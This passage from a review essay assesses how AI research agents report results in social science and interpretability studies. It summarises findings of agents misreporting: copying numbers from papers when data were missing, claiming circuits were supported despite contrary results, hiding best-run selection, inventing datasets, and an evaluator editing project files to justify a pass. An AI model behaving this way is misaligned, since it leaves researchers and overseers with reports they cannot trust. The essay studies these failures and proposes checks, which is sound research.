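In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, an overlapping team, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), gave agents the data and code from social science papers and asked them to report particular results. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, contains 221 tasks from 54 papers. For 211 tasks, the researchers had run the code three times and obtained the published result each time. The other ten tasks lack necessary data, so the right answer is "No Data". For example, one task asks how many American respondents cheated on a survey, but the archive contains only the German sample.

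These ten tasks test whether an agent will tell a requester that the expected answer isn't there. This is closely related to reporting a refutation, but missing data don't show that a finding is false. The researchers ran the benchmark with only the code and data, then added the original paper, and then added an instruction. In the instruction, a "principal investigator" who wanted to report uncertainty transparently asked for the results that best matched the paper. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

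| Agent and tasks | Code and data | With the paper | With the paper and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all 221 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 94.1 |
| Claude Code, the ten without data | 100 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Codex, all 221 | 62.1 | 65.4 | 74.1 |
| Codex, the ten without data | 100 | 90.0 | 60.0 |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute both agents' lower scores on the ten tasks to the instruction, but for Claude Code they compare against runs that did not include the paper. Once Claude Code had the paper, adding the instruction did not lower its score further. The instruction does seem to have hurt Codex, whose correct answers fell from 27 of 30 to 18 of 30, though this estimate is rough because the 30 answers are three attempts at the same ten tasks. When the agents went wrong, they substituted plausible numbers drawn from the paper.

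As Codex's performance on the full benchmark improved, the share of tasks for which it produced no result fell from 12.2% with the paper to 0.5% with the instruction. The researchers suggest that pressure made it persist through errors. That may be right, but the correct answer on the 211 reproducible tasks is the published one, so an agent that copied the number from the paper would score as well as one that repaired the code and ran it.

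Someone who asks an agent to check a published circuit will normally supply the paper, and the model may already remember it if the circuit is famous. Claude Code's results suggest that having the expected answer can be enough to keep an agent from reporting that a task can't be done, even without further pressure from the requester.

Neither agent was consistently more susceptible. Nearly the same wording changed Claude Code's verdicts on immigration and left Codex's mostly unchanged, but on the missing-data tasks it hurt Codex's performance and not Claude Code's. The model versions and tasks both differed between the studies, so a good result for one agent on one kind of task is weak evidence about another kind.

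### Asking for flaws instead

If requests for support distort reports, asking for criticism is a natural remedy. Balani and Panda tested pressure towards both support and criticism. They gave an unnamed language model summaries of invented results from a two-condition experiment and asked it to explain what the data showed. One summary described a real effect. In another, an apparent effect disappeared after controlling for response length. The other two showed no effect, one with enough data to be informative and one with too little.

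Each summary appeared with four prompts: a neutral one, one demanding complete honesty, one asking for the most persuasive positive case, and one asking the model to look only for weaknesses. A second model compared each answer with the correct interpretation. The table gives the number of answers, out of 30, whose conclusion the second model judged factually wrong.

| What the data show | Neutral | Honest | Seek support | Seek flaws |
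|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 29 |
| An effect explained by length | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No effect, enough data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No effect found, too little data | 1 | 4 | 30 | 21 |

Asking for support almost never led the model to claim an effect that wasn't there. In most of the 30 errors in the last row, it instead treated a small, inconclusive study as good evidence of no effect. Asking for flaws made it doubt a real effect in 29 of 30 answers, for reasons such as the sample size or results that looked too uniform. The same request could lead an interpretability agent to produce false refutations, which would be no better for the record than missing true ones.

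Tone changed much more often than content. When the data clearly showed no effect, asking for support made the tone too positive or too negative in 27 of 30 answers, but none got the conclusion wrong. A report can therefore include a refutation in a tone that is likely to make readers underrate it.

The exact counts warrant caution. The judge marked nearly all the answers that doubted the real effect as both factually wrong and changed only in tone, even though the paper's definitions require a correct conclusion for the second category. The flaw-seeking prompt also told the model to focus exclusively on weaknesses, so a model that gave a one-sided answer was partly following instructions.

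The row without errors may be the most useful for designing reports. The summary stated outright that the effect had failed its control for length, and none of the prompts got the model to describe the effect as real. An interpretability report could similarly put the failed control beside the headline score, so that whoever writes the conclusion has to address it. However, the model in this test had little left to interpret, and an agent that designs its own experiments may never run the control.

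### Which pressures reach the evidence

Assigning agents a belief had little effect, and they refused a blatant request for statistically significant results. Telling Claude Code to select supporting results changed its verdicts much more than its pooled estimates. Asher and colleagues' uncertainty prompt changed the analysis itself. Giving agents the published paper led some to report a number they lacked the data to calculate.

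A second reader could catch the changed verdicts and the copied numbers by comparing the logs with the report, but this would not help where pressure had influenced the choice of experiments. In the notation used earlier, pressure on the verdict lowers $r_-$ (reporting a contrary result), and pressure on the analysis lowers $o_-$ (obtaining one).

Nobody appears to have published a comparable interpretability experiment, in which agents study the same feature or circuit and only the requester's expectation changes. Haklay and colleagues always asked for a component's role, and Tan and colleagues always asked for a feature that fits a concept.

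There is reason to expect a larger effect in interpretability research than in the immigration study. Interpretability agents write their own test texts and choose their own ablations, and Asher and colleagues found the most inflation where the analysis was most flexible. But a counterexample such as a "cat" feature that responds strongly to "catalytic converter" is easier to interpret than a table of regressions, and might be as hard to explain away as the failed control for length.

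A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could ask one group of agents to "find the feature for sarcasm" and ask another "does this dictionary contain a feature for sarcasm?", giving both the same dictionary, tools and budget. They would then count how many contrary results each group obtained and how many it reported. They would need to include some concepts for which they knew the dictionary had no good feature, because otherwise they could not tell a sycophantic "yes" from a correct one.

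## How agents select and defend favourable results

A research agent can draw a favourable conclusion that its own results contradict, even when no one has asked it to. The most direct evidence in interpretability comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which introduces MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that reads a project's report, inspects the code and runs it. The study has no control group that would separate bias from ordinary error, so experiments from other sciences are also relevant.

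### An audit of 30 interpretability projects

Agents produced 20 of the 30 projects. Ten of these replicated published work, such as the Mary-and-John circuit, and ten took up open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten projects were code repositories that human researchers had released with their papers. MechEvalAgent answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each project, covering whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether someone else can reproduce them and whether they hold for other models or data. It evaluated each project three times, and an item counted as failed if any of the three evaluations failed it. Three of the paper's authors then answered the same questions, each taking a share of the projects.

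None of the 20 agent projects reported error bars or a similar measure of uncertainty for their main results, and neither did four of the ten human projects. Agents and humans were close over the whole list, however, with agent replications passing 75.0% of items, open-ended agent projects 75.7% and human repositories 78.9%.

Seven of the 30 projects, or 23.3%, failed to justify their key choices and conclusions. Bai and colleagues discuss this as a weakness of agents' work, but the figure includes human projects too. At least two of the seven came from agents, so the agents' failure rate is between 10% and 35%. A project can also fail this item by leaving a design choice unexplained, so 23.3% does not measure how often agents drew conclusions that their evidence contradicted.

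Two agents clearly drew such conclusions. One was replicating the Mary-and-John circuit and measured how much of the full model's preference for the right name its version kept. The result was −4.2%, which means the agent's circuit slightly favoured the wrong name on average. The agent still wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

This counts as an unreported refutation, though the circuit may not be wrong. Miller and colleagues obtained scores below 0% for the published circuit by changing only the ablation, so the agent's test may have been faulty. But a faulty test doesn't support the hypothesis either. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its memory of the published work. If so, the failure would be hard to spot, because a reader who knows the original paper would find the conclusion unsurprising.

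The other agent was looking for the components that let a model recognise unanswerable questions. It ablated the circuit it had found and, for comparison, a random set of components. Ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of the random ablation, yet the agent still claimed that the circuit was important. Backup heads could hide a circuit's importance, but the agent would have had to show that they did so here.

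Not every mistake made an agent's work look better. An agent studying how a model completes acronyms tested its circuit on only the first 20 examples, did not disclose this, and reported a correlation of 0.66. When MechEvalAgent used the full dataset, the correlation rose to 0.72. In another project, the human evaluators criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason. The code shows that it switched only because another model had failed to load.

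These two cases look like careless documentation. The agents' errors on the two contradicted circuits do favour the circuits, but Bai and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so they cannot show whether agents are equally likely to dismiss a circuit that their tests support.

### How far to trust the evaluator

The human evaluators found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them, along with 51 that the humans missed. Most of the 51 concerned reproducing or generalising the results, not overclaiming, so 51 is not a count of missed refutations. Some are also debatable. For example, MechEvalAgent marked copied blocks of code as redundant where humans usually accepted them.

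One of the 20 problems that only humans noticed comes closer to selective reporting. An agent studying multilingual instructions reported a neuron's support value as +0.13, as though this were its average over the full task, but the value came from translation alone.

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the evaluator, one that saw only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the human evaluators fell from above 80% to about 45% on average. The restricted versions mostly erred by failing too many items, and an evaluator that rejects whatever it can't check will also reject honest refutations.

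The full evaluator was biased towards passing work. In early trials it sometimes played down negative evidence or, against instructions, edited a project's files to justify a pass. Stricter prompts mostly stopped this, but Bai and colleagues still describe "a reluctance to provide negative feedback" and a tendency to resolve ambiguous items in the project's favour.

Treating one failure in three runs as a failure overall partly compensates for this. If the evaluator detects a real fault in half of its runs, at least one of three independent runs will detect it 87.5% of the time. The rule also increases false alarms, so a false alarm that occurs in 5% of runs will affect about 14% of projects. Three runs of one model are not really independent, so both effects should be smaller in practice.

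The study does not measure how often agents withhold negative results. MechEvalAgent checks whether a report's conclusions match the recorded results, so an agent that ran a test, got a contrary result and left it out could still pass. Another check compares the code with the final version of the plan, which the agent may have revised after a disappointing result. Bai and colleagues also did not include a task that they knew had no circuit. For the sarcasm project, they prompted the agent to identify a "precise circuit".

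### The same data and opposite beliefs

To show bias, researchers need two groups of agents that differ only in which result they might favour. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, created these groups by assigning agents opposing beliefs in their prompts. They used four disputed questions, about immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body mass.

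For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received its opposite. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same data. Every agent was told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results available, and then chose one of the 100 models as its headline finding.

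Because the researchers logged every model, they could trace where the two groups diverged. Let $G_k$ be the difference between the groups' average estimates in round $k$, and $G_{final}$ the difference between the findings they chose to report. Then

$$G_{final} = G_1 + (G_{10} - G_1) + (G_{final} - G_{10})$$

The first bracket is the contribution of exploration (choosing which models to try), and the second is the contribution of selection (choosing which result to report). $G_1$ was close to zero on all four questions. The gap then grew over the ten rounds and widened again when the agents picked their headline findings.

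Agents with a favourable view of immigration tended to report that it raised support for welfare, and agents with an unfavourable view tended to report that it lowered support. The two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, compared with 2.8 points among 42 teams of human researchers with known views. The gap in statistical significance was far larger for the agents. Their z-scores (the estimate divided by its standard error) differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

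The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship on average. The two groups still reported opposing effects, 0.8 points apart, even though the data supported neither.

Much of the divergence came from ordinary choices. An analyst can measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country (the stock) or by the number arriving (the flow). With the other choices held equal, using the stock cut the odds of a positive result to about a ninth, and using the flow raised them about fivefold. Agents that favoured immigration had 2.2 times the odds of using the flow. A similar gap remained when Miao and colleagues prescribed the measures of both immigration and welfare support.

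In the logs, agents also questioned unwelcome results more closely. Two agents got almost the same small negative estimates from a basic model. The agent that opposed immigration took them as a consistent finding, while the one that favoured it wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to control for stable differences between countries.

That objection is reasonable, and across all the logged models, removing those differences made a positive result less likely. The bias came from raising the objection only after an unfavourable result. An interpretability agent could show the same bias by looking for backup heads only when an ablation has a disappointingly small effect.

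### Why review did not catch it

A second language model reviewed the headline analyses and found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160, or 86%. Miao and colleagues also had 40 of them reviewed by people with doctoral-level training in statistics, three to an analysis, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the 40, or 78%. Agreement between the human reviewers was fairly low, so passing review is a loose standard here. But the language model's pass rate was not noticeably lower under either belief, and the gaps described above include only analyses that it passed.

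The reviewers read a summary of the one analysis each agent had chosen. They could judge whether it was defensible, but they could not tell that the agent had picked it from 100. Miao and colleagues therefore propose the m-value, covered in a later section, to measure how extreme a finding is among the analyses that someone could have reported.

This is the clearest evidence of bias in agents' research. Both groups used the same model, so a difference in skill cannot explain the gap. In the earlier notation, selection lowers $r_-$, and exploration lowers $o_-$ because the agent becomes less likely to run the analyses that would go against its belief.

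The prompt supplied the belief, as in the experiments on sycophancy, so the result does not show which view an agent favours when nobody assigns it one. Alizadeh and colleagues also assigned agents a belief about immigration and found almost no change in the estimates. This may be because they pooled all of an agent's regressions and did not require ten rounds of further search. Miao and colleagues also found almost no effect in the first round.

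### A false prior rejected, a false mechanism defended

Rejecting someone else's false claim does not prevent an agent from defending one of its own. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave agents a problem from particle physics, which was to tell muons from electrons by the light they produce in a simulated detector buried in ice. A muon's light arrives with a sharp front and a thin tail. An electron sets off a shower of particles, and its light is spread over about ten nanoseconds. A good way to separate them is the fraction of photons that arrive within a short window $W$ after the first one:

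$$f(W) = \frac{\text{number of photons with } t_i - t_{first} < W}{\text{number of photons in the event}}$$

In one set of runs, the fraction averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, with a one-nanosecond window and the detector 10 metres away.

In the instructions for five runs, Eulig falsely claimed that electrons should have the higher fraction. All five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, rejected the claim based on their own measurements. One of them then chose a different measure, the standard deviation of the arrival times. It explained that the geometry of a muon's track spreads the light over 10–15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread was 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres, barely more than for electrons.

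Eulig classed four of the 20 runs with Opus 4.6 as defending a mechanism that the agent's own data contradicted. Three of the four had open-ended instructions with no planted claim. In each of these three, the agent measured the share of photons in the first 20–25% of an event's own duration. At 10 metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper front.

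They had misread an effect of photon count. Electron events had a median of 114 photons, and muon events had a median of 14. With so many photons, an electron event usually had a few late ones that stretched its duration, so most of its light fell within the first quarter. At 25 metres, where both kinds of event had about four photons, the share of light in the first quarter was 0.51 for both.

Three of the four runs therefore contain missed refutations. Calculating the fraction for a fixed window from their data would have reversed the order, but none of the three agents did this. Nothing in the task gave them a reason to prefer electrons, so the most likely cause is a shared error of reasoning. The fourth run contains an unreported refutation, because the contrary numbers were already in the agent's tables. This resembles GLM-5.2's dismissal of a strong response from a patient without symptoms.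 It could reflect a preference for the chosen answer, but one run is not enough to tell.

Eulig classified the runs alone and after the fact, based on the agents' final reports. A run could not count as a failure if the agent didn't explain its final measure. Including eight further runs with two Gemini models, there were 28 runs. Agents explained their final measure in 21 of them, and seven of those 21 fell into the contradicted group. Instructions that included challenging one's own conclusions seemed to help Opus 4.6, which had no such failures in five runs, but both Gemini models failed under the same instructions.

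### Testing an explanation under new conditions

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check, where a regime is a set of conditions such as the distance to the detector. It has four steps:

1. Take the agent's stated explanation of why its measure works.
2. Turn it into a prediction about the direction of a difference, under nearby conditions that the agent did not use to support the explanation.
3. Look up the data for those conditions, or run the simulation once more.
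4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the explanation before anyone accepts it.

One Gemini model argued that electrons always have the larger spread in arrival times. Its own data showed a larger spread for muons at 20 and 25 metres, so no new experiment was needed to refute the explanation.

The check is also easy to apply to features. Claude Opus 5 concluded that its first "cat" feature tracked the letters "cat". If so, a passage without those letters should activate the feature less than the sentence about a sleeping cat did. Kimi K3's market passage activated it more, so this one comparison would have shown that the letter explanation needed review.

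For a circuit, the new conditions could be sentences with a different structure. But texts can vary in unlimited ways, unlike distance from a detector, which is one number. An agent could therefore choose texts on which its explanation is sure to succeed, so someone else should probably choose them.

The check flagged four of the seven contradicted explanations. Eulig found the other three only by recalculating the fixed-window fraction, which requires knowing the right measure beforehand. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so the fact that they caught all seven is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch. An explanation that passes may still be wrong.

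The check can also flag a correct explanation if there are too few new data. At 25 metres, the one-nanosecond fraction averaged 0.428 for muons and 0.418 for electrons over roughly 500 events of each kind, a difference within one standard error. If those are the true averages, a run with 50 events of each kind would give electrons the higher average more than a third of the time by chance. Anyone who applies the check to a feature or circuit needs enough texts that a correct explanation is unlikely to fail by chance.

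### When the best run becomes the result

Research software can favour good results even if the agent has no belief to defend. Luo and colleagues' swapped-results experiment showed that two systems select methods partly on test scores. To check whether the systems exploited test data, the researchers also flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A method should then not score much above 80% or 70% on the test set, but four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%.

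The system sometimes replaced the supplied datasets with smaller or invented ones, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. It did not train on the test data. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system favoured whatever was easier to run and scored well. They found no evidence that either system deliberately chose flattering metrics. The cause may be a shortcut, but the results in these papers are still inflated.

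Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to audit finished projects. Given only the paper, it caught 32% of the projects in which a system had selected its result after seeing the test scores. With the logs and code it caught 67%, and the rate of false alarms stayed at about a quarter. With only the paper, this auditor missed most cases, whereas Bai and colleagues' report-only evaluator was too harsh, probably because the two had to answer different questions. An evaluator that has to confirm that code runs, but can't run it, tends to answer no. An auditor looking for hidden selection has nothing to object to when the paper mentions only the selected result.

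Agents also attach real numbers to the wrong experiments. *Beyond fabrication* traced 256 numerical claims in 18 papers that agents had written on open scientific problems. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The +0.13 that an agent gave as a neuron's average is a mistake of this kind. A check that only searched the agent's files for the reported value accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

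This is good evidence of error, but not yet of bias. The labels record whether a number came from the right source, but not whether the wrong number looked better. If agents misattribute numbers carelessly, about half the mistakes should make their results look worse, as in the acronym project. Someone could test this by comparing each misattributed number with the correct one.

*Beyond fabrication* also cites the case study InnovationEval (Owen, 2026), which comes closer to showing bias. Agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show they were aware of the practice. After Owen removed the selection that broke the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

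If ten runs differ only by normally distributed chance, the best of them will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above their true mean. When the standard deviation between runs is one percentage point, an agent that reports only the best run can therefore claim a gain of about 1.5 points without having improved anything. An interpretability agent would do something similar if it trained ten SAEs from different random starting points and reported only the one with the best labelling scores.

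### Agents that gave up their hypotheses

Some agents readily drop favourable claims. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents abandoned ambitious hypotheses when experiments failed. Seven of the 11 collaborators who gave predictions beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or search for significant ones, but the logs did not support this prediction. Subagents working for the main agent invented or misreported results in five instances. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

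One of the two projects, whose agent concluded that no signal from inside a model could work, is close to interpretability. The task was to detect when a model's input data had changed in kind. The agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the deadline. Its early tests were small, and it relied mostly on artificial changes to the data.

The run is evidence against the idea that agents always protect favourable claims, but the data did not support the agent's refutation, because a hypothesis can fail a weak test and still be true. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also reported a negative finding from tests that were too small.

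Later in the first run, a replication on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the negative finding. The agent checked the statistics and found an error in the replication. It was right to check, but the published account does not show whether it examined supporting results as closely. If it did not, it was protecting its existing conclusion, which in this case was negative. Kirgis and colleagues add that the task required a paper and did not let the agent abstain, which may have encouraged it to settle on a negative result.

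### What carries over to features and circuits

The process that Miao and colleagues observed requires many defensible analyses and an agent free to choose among them, and circuit research provides both. If an agent can ablate either heads or connections, replace activations in any of three ways, use any of three metrics and test on any of six sets of sentences, it has $2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 6 = 108$ possible analyses, slightly more than each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted. The Mary-and-John circuit's scores showed how much such choices can matter. If the agent reports only one defensible analysis, chosen for its favourable result, a reviewer will probably find nothing wrong with it.

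Miao and colleagues' agents had a fixed survey dataset, so a sceptic could only reanalyse the same answers. In interpretability, someone who doubts a feature's label can write a new sentence and measure the feature's response in seconds. Selective exploration should therefore be easier to expose than in survey research, provided that a person or agent with no stake in the label writes the sentences.

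The size of the bias may be different in interpretability research. Views on immigration come with familiar arguments and preferred measures that an agent can use when choosing an analysis, but claims about attention heads usually don't. The closest equivalent is a famous published result. An agent that remembers the Mary-and-John paper has something like an assigned belief, and it may also know which tests supported the original claim. This could explain why the report called −4.2% strong support, but the agent may also have simply misread the result.

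Researchers could separate the two by running the sarcasm test proposed in the previous section in ten logged rounds. Some agents would be told to find the feature, and others would be asked whether one exists. If the two groups' results start out similar and then diverge, the wording of the request is influencing which tests the agents run. If the groups get the same results but report them differently, the problem is in which results they choose to report. Careless misreading should affect both groups about equally and leave no consistent gap between them.

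## Whether automation would expose a wrong decomposition

The biases described so far mostly affect claims about one feature or one circuit. If networks don't divide into such parts at all, that would cast doubt on most of those claims at once. Handing the research to agents could speed up or delay finding this out.

### The case for finding out sooner

Interpretability suits automation unusually well. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025), a co-author of the MechEvalAgent study, calls it a "dream problem" for research agents. Tan notes that most experiments need only a model and some computing power, toolkits already exist, and researchers can check many claims causally, such as by ablation.

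Causal checks matter because correlations can mislead. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, describes an image model that detects dog heads. The layers just before the detector already respond to snouts, fur and eyes, so a probe trained on one of them will find a "dog detector" even if that layer is better described in terms of the parts. According to the article, the critical benefit of mechanistic work is that it can establish whether a claim such as "this layer detects dogs" is true.

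Agents could also compare rival explanations systematically. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, Barez imagines a component of a medical model that is active for a 72-year-old patient. The component might respond to age or to risk factors in general. The proposed system would write cases that distinguish the two explanations, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly one with few. Barez also complains that interpretability studies are done in isolation and their findings don't accumulate. The system would log the outcome of every intervention and learn which tools work for which problems.

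Neither Tan nor Barez claims that automation will show whether features and circuits are the right units, and nobody appears to have argued this at length. But the argument follows easily from theirs, because scale can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of labels fail a demanding test if the decomposition is right and 45% fail if it is wrong. If $k$ labels out of $n$ fail independently, the odds that the decomposition is wrong are multiplied by

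$$\left(\frac{0.45}{0.40}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{0.55}{0.60}\right)^{n-k}$$

A researcher who tests 100 labels and sees 45 fail should multiply the odds that the decomposition is wrong by only 1.7, while agents that test 1,000 and see 450 fail should multiply them by about 170. The failure rate is 45% in both cases, but one person working by hand would probably never test enough labels to notice that it was too high.

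### Tasks with no way to answer "none"

Tan is optimistic, but he thinks automation will advance interpretability only if researchers can also automate some of the evaluation. He describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none, and one whose "validation" only checked whether a component was on a list. Automation may therefore not expose a wrong decomposition even when causal tests are easy to run, because agents may not run them.

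Even a diligent agent can only give the answers its task allows. *SAEScientist-Bench*, by Yuqiao Tan and colleagues, required one feature number from every run, and its scoring did not allow for the answer that no feature in the dictionary fitted.

The search for a tax-filing feature shows why an agent might want to give that answer. Claude Opus 5 compared the reference feature with another candidate on several texts:

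| Text about | Reference feature | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Income below the filing threshold | 9.12 | 58.00 |
| Itemised deductions | 32.83 | 46.92 |
| A form for extending the deadline | 0.90 | 46.75 |
| A local property tax rate | 0.00 | 1.12 |

Tan and colleagues interpret the candidate as a feature for specialised forms and the reference as one for the broader concept. If they are right, the broader feature barely responds to a common part of tax filing. Several features may share the concept, as happens in feature absorption, or the dictionary may divide the subject in a way that doesn't match the concept. An agent could report either conclusion, but it would still have to submit a single number.

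The scoring also counts a shortfall from the reference feature as the agent's failure. But for property listings, the reference feature had a steering score of 39.4, while two features that agents chose scored 90.0 and 94.4. Tan and colleagues list multiple reference features and multi-feature circuits as future work.

Circuit tasks can have the same limitation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduces an agent called HyVE that receives a circuit and explains its components one by one. If a test refutes a hypothesis, HyVE adds that hypothesis to a list of rejected ones and proposes another. At the end, it gives each component one of five role tags, such as "aggregator" or "router". It can't conclude that the circuit has the wrong boundaries, or that a component has no single role.

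That restriction is reasonable in HyVE's main benchmark, because the developers built the 84 small networks from programs and trained them to keep the intended circuits. The paper also tries HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. It suggests using agents to stress-test existing circuit analyses and look for missed mechanisms, but for such a stress test to be useful, the agent would have to be allowed to reject the circuit.

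### An agent asked to improve the method

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes what an agent did when asked to improve a method rather than question its premise. The post's author, who helped develop an artificial benchmark called SynthSAEBench, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to raise SAE scores on it and left Claude running overnight. In each round, Claude came up with an idea, implemented it, ran the experiment and wrote a report.

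In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) create artificial activations by adding together a few of 16,384 known directions. Because they know the true features, they can match each SAE feature to one and calculate an F1 score, which is high only if the SAE feature is active on most of the inputs that contain the true feature and on few others. The best SAE they tested scored 0.88, while an ordinary probe trained on the correct labels scored 0.97.

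By morning, Claude had raised the SAE's score to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from the author, Claude raised it to 0.97, matching the probe. One improvement came from a 2010 paper that the author had never heard of. With this change, the encoder makes a first guess at the active features, checks what the guess leaves unexplained, and corrects the guess.

The request was legitimate and Claude carried it out well. But no score on this benchmark could have counted against the decomposition, because the artificial activations are sparse sums of directions by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. An SAE that fails even when activations have this form is unlikely to work on a real model, but success on the benchmark isn't evidence that real activations have it.

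The author has not yet been able to show that the improvements carry over to language models, where the new encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best on artificial data. The author suspects that Claude partly tuned its design to this one benchmark. Another possibility is that real activations differ from the artificial ones in some way that matters, which would be more interesting for judging the decomposition. Claude had no reason to investigate that as part of its task.

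The experiment also qualifies the claim that tests take little time or money. Measuring a feature's response to a new sentence takes seconds, but the author estimates that properly evaluating one change to an SAE on a real model can easily cost over $1,000. Agents can also produce false refutations with little effort. In one round, Claude's code tested nothing because of a bug, yet Claude confidently declared that the idea didn't work until the author told it to check.

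Better SAEs could still make the decomposition easier to test. If a design recovers known features almost perfectly on varied artificial data and then fails on a real model, the failure is harder to blame on the design. Claude's SAE did not quite recover features that well. Its features were active at the right times, but their directions had an average similarity of 0.84 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

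### What a failed label refutes

Suppose an agent finds that a feature labelled "February" is also active on sentences about March. The label may be wrong, the SAE's training may have merged two features that the network represents separately, or the network may not represent months as separate features. The measurement is compatible with all three explanations, so someone who wants to keep the decomposition can always blame the label or the training.

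Blaming the label or the training rather than the decomposition would often be correct. *AxBench* showed that a dictionary can contain a good detector for a concept under the wrong label. In SynthSAEBench, even the best published SAE fell short of the probe on data where the decomposition was true, which shows that training can also be at fault.

Small differences in training can greatly affect how well a dictionary recovers the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the Matryoshka design recovered them best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on the same benchmark, with its own settings and a slightly different measure of recovery, and Matryoshka came last. At the denser of two settings, the Matryoshka dictionary accounted for 84% of the variation in the data, but its average similarity to the true features was only 0.375. An agent given this dictionary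 could reject many labels without learning anything about whether the decomposition was right.

The test itself may also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked the measures in SAEBench and found two whose scores could fall as an SAE received more training. Both involve removing features and measuring the effect on probes. The paper also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each from three random starting points. On several measures, a different variant scored best for each starting point. An agent that ran such a comparison from only one starting point could easily mistake noise for a refutation.

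All of this weakens the argument from scale. The earlier calculation assumed that 40% of labels would fail if the decomposition were right, but nobody knows that rate for real dictionaries, and it could depend on the agent. The circuits in HyVE's benchmark are correct by design, yet the best underlying model gave 21% of components the wrong tag, and the worst gave 33%. If a weak labelling model could produce a 45% failure rate on its own, then 450 failures in 1,000 would be no evidence against the decomposition, and testing a million labels wouldn't change that.

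Supporters of the decomposition have the same problem with successes. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* is an essay about how far the idea of features extends. In a comment below it, the author recalls that the idea seemed to get "a bit like a validation" when SAEs began to find interpretable features. If a good label counts in favour of the decomposition, a bad one has to count against it to some extent, so researchers can't blame every failure on the SAE.

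### A test that separates the explanations

A better approach is to find a prediction that differs between the decomposition and a rival account. Barez notes that a model may represent concepts as curved shapes instead of single directions. The simplest case is a circle. For example, a small model that completes sentences such as "The month after January is" might have a separate feature for each month, or place the months around a circle like the hours on a clock.

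Three experiments could help explain why the "February" feature failed:

| Possible fault | Experiment | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The label | Choose a feature by its recorded activity, ignoring labels | Another feature tracks February accurately |
| The SAE's training | Train the same kind of SAE on artificial data with twelve separate features | The SAE mixes those up too |
| The decomposition | Average the model's activations for January and March, then patch the result into the model | The model answers "March" |

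The last experiment works because the two accounts predict different answers. If the months are separate features, the average is half January and half March. The model should then answer "February", the month after January, or "April", the month after March. On the circle, put January at 30 degrees, February at 60 and March at 90. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos 30^\circ, \sin 30^\circ) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\cos 90^\circ, \sin 90^\circ) = (0.43,\ 0.75) \approx 0.87\,(\cos 60^\circ, \sin 60^\circ)$$

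This points exactly at February, so the model should answer "March". The experimenter can repeat the test with all twelve pairs of months that are two apart. If the model gives the answer the circle predicts for eleven of them, neither a bad label nor a badly trained SAE can explain the result, because the experiment uses only the model's own activations. An unrelated answer such as "Monday" would support neither account, since averaging can create an activation that never occurs in normal use.

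A dictionary could pass the usual tests here and still be wrong about the units. Twelve directions spaced around the circle would reconstruct every month exactly, with one correctly labeled feature active at a time. The dictionary would also describe the average of January and March as February, at a strength of 0.87. But if the features were separate, half of one plus half of another shouldn't produce a third.

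Even a clear result would refute the decomposition only for the months of the year. A model could store the months on a circle and still have a separate direction for most other concepts. According to the essay on the strong feature hypothesis, weaker versions of the hypothesis are probably true and the strong versions probably aren't. One proposed safety strategy is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe, but according to the essay, this is probably not a good strategy if the strong version is false.

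### When each side would be right

The optimists would be right if agents tested thousands of concepts the way months were tested. The share of concepts on which the rival wins would then directly measure how far the decomposition holds. Agents would have to be allowed to answer that no feature fits, and researchers would need to know how often the same agents fail on artificial models where the decomposition is true.

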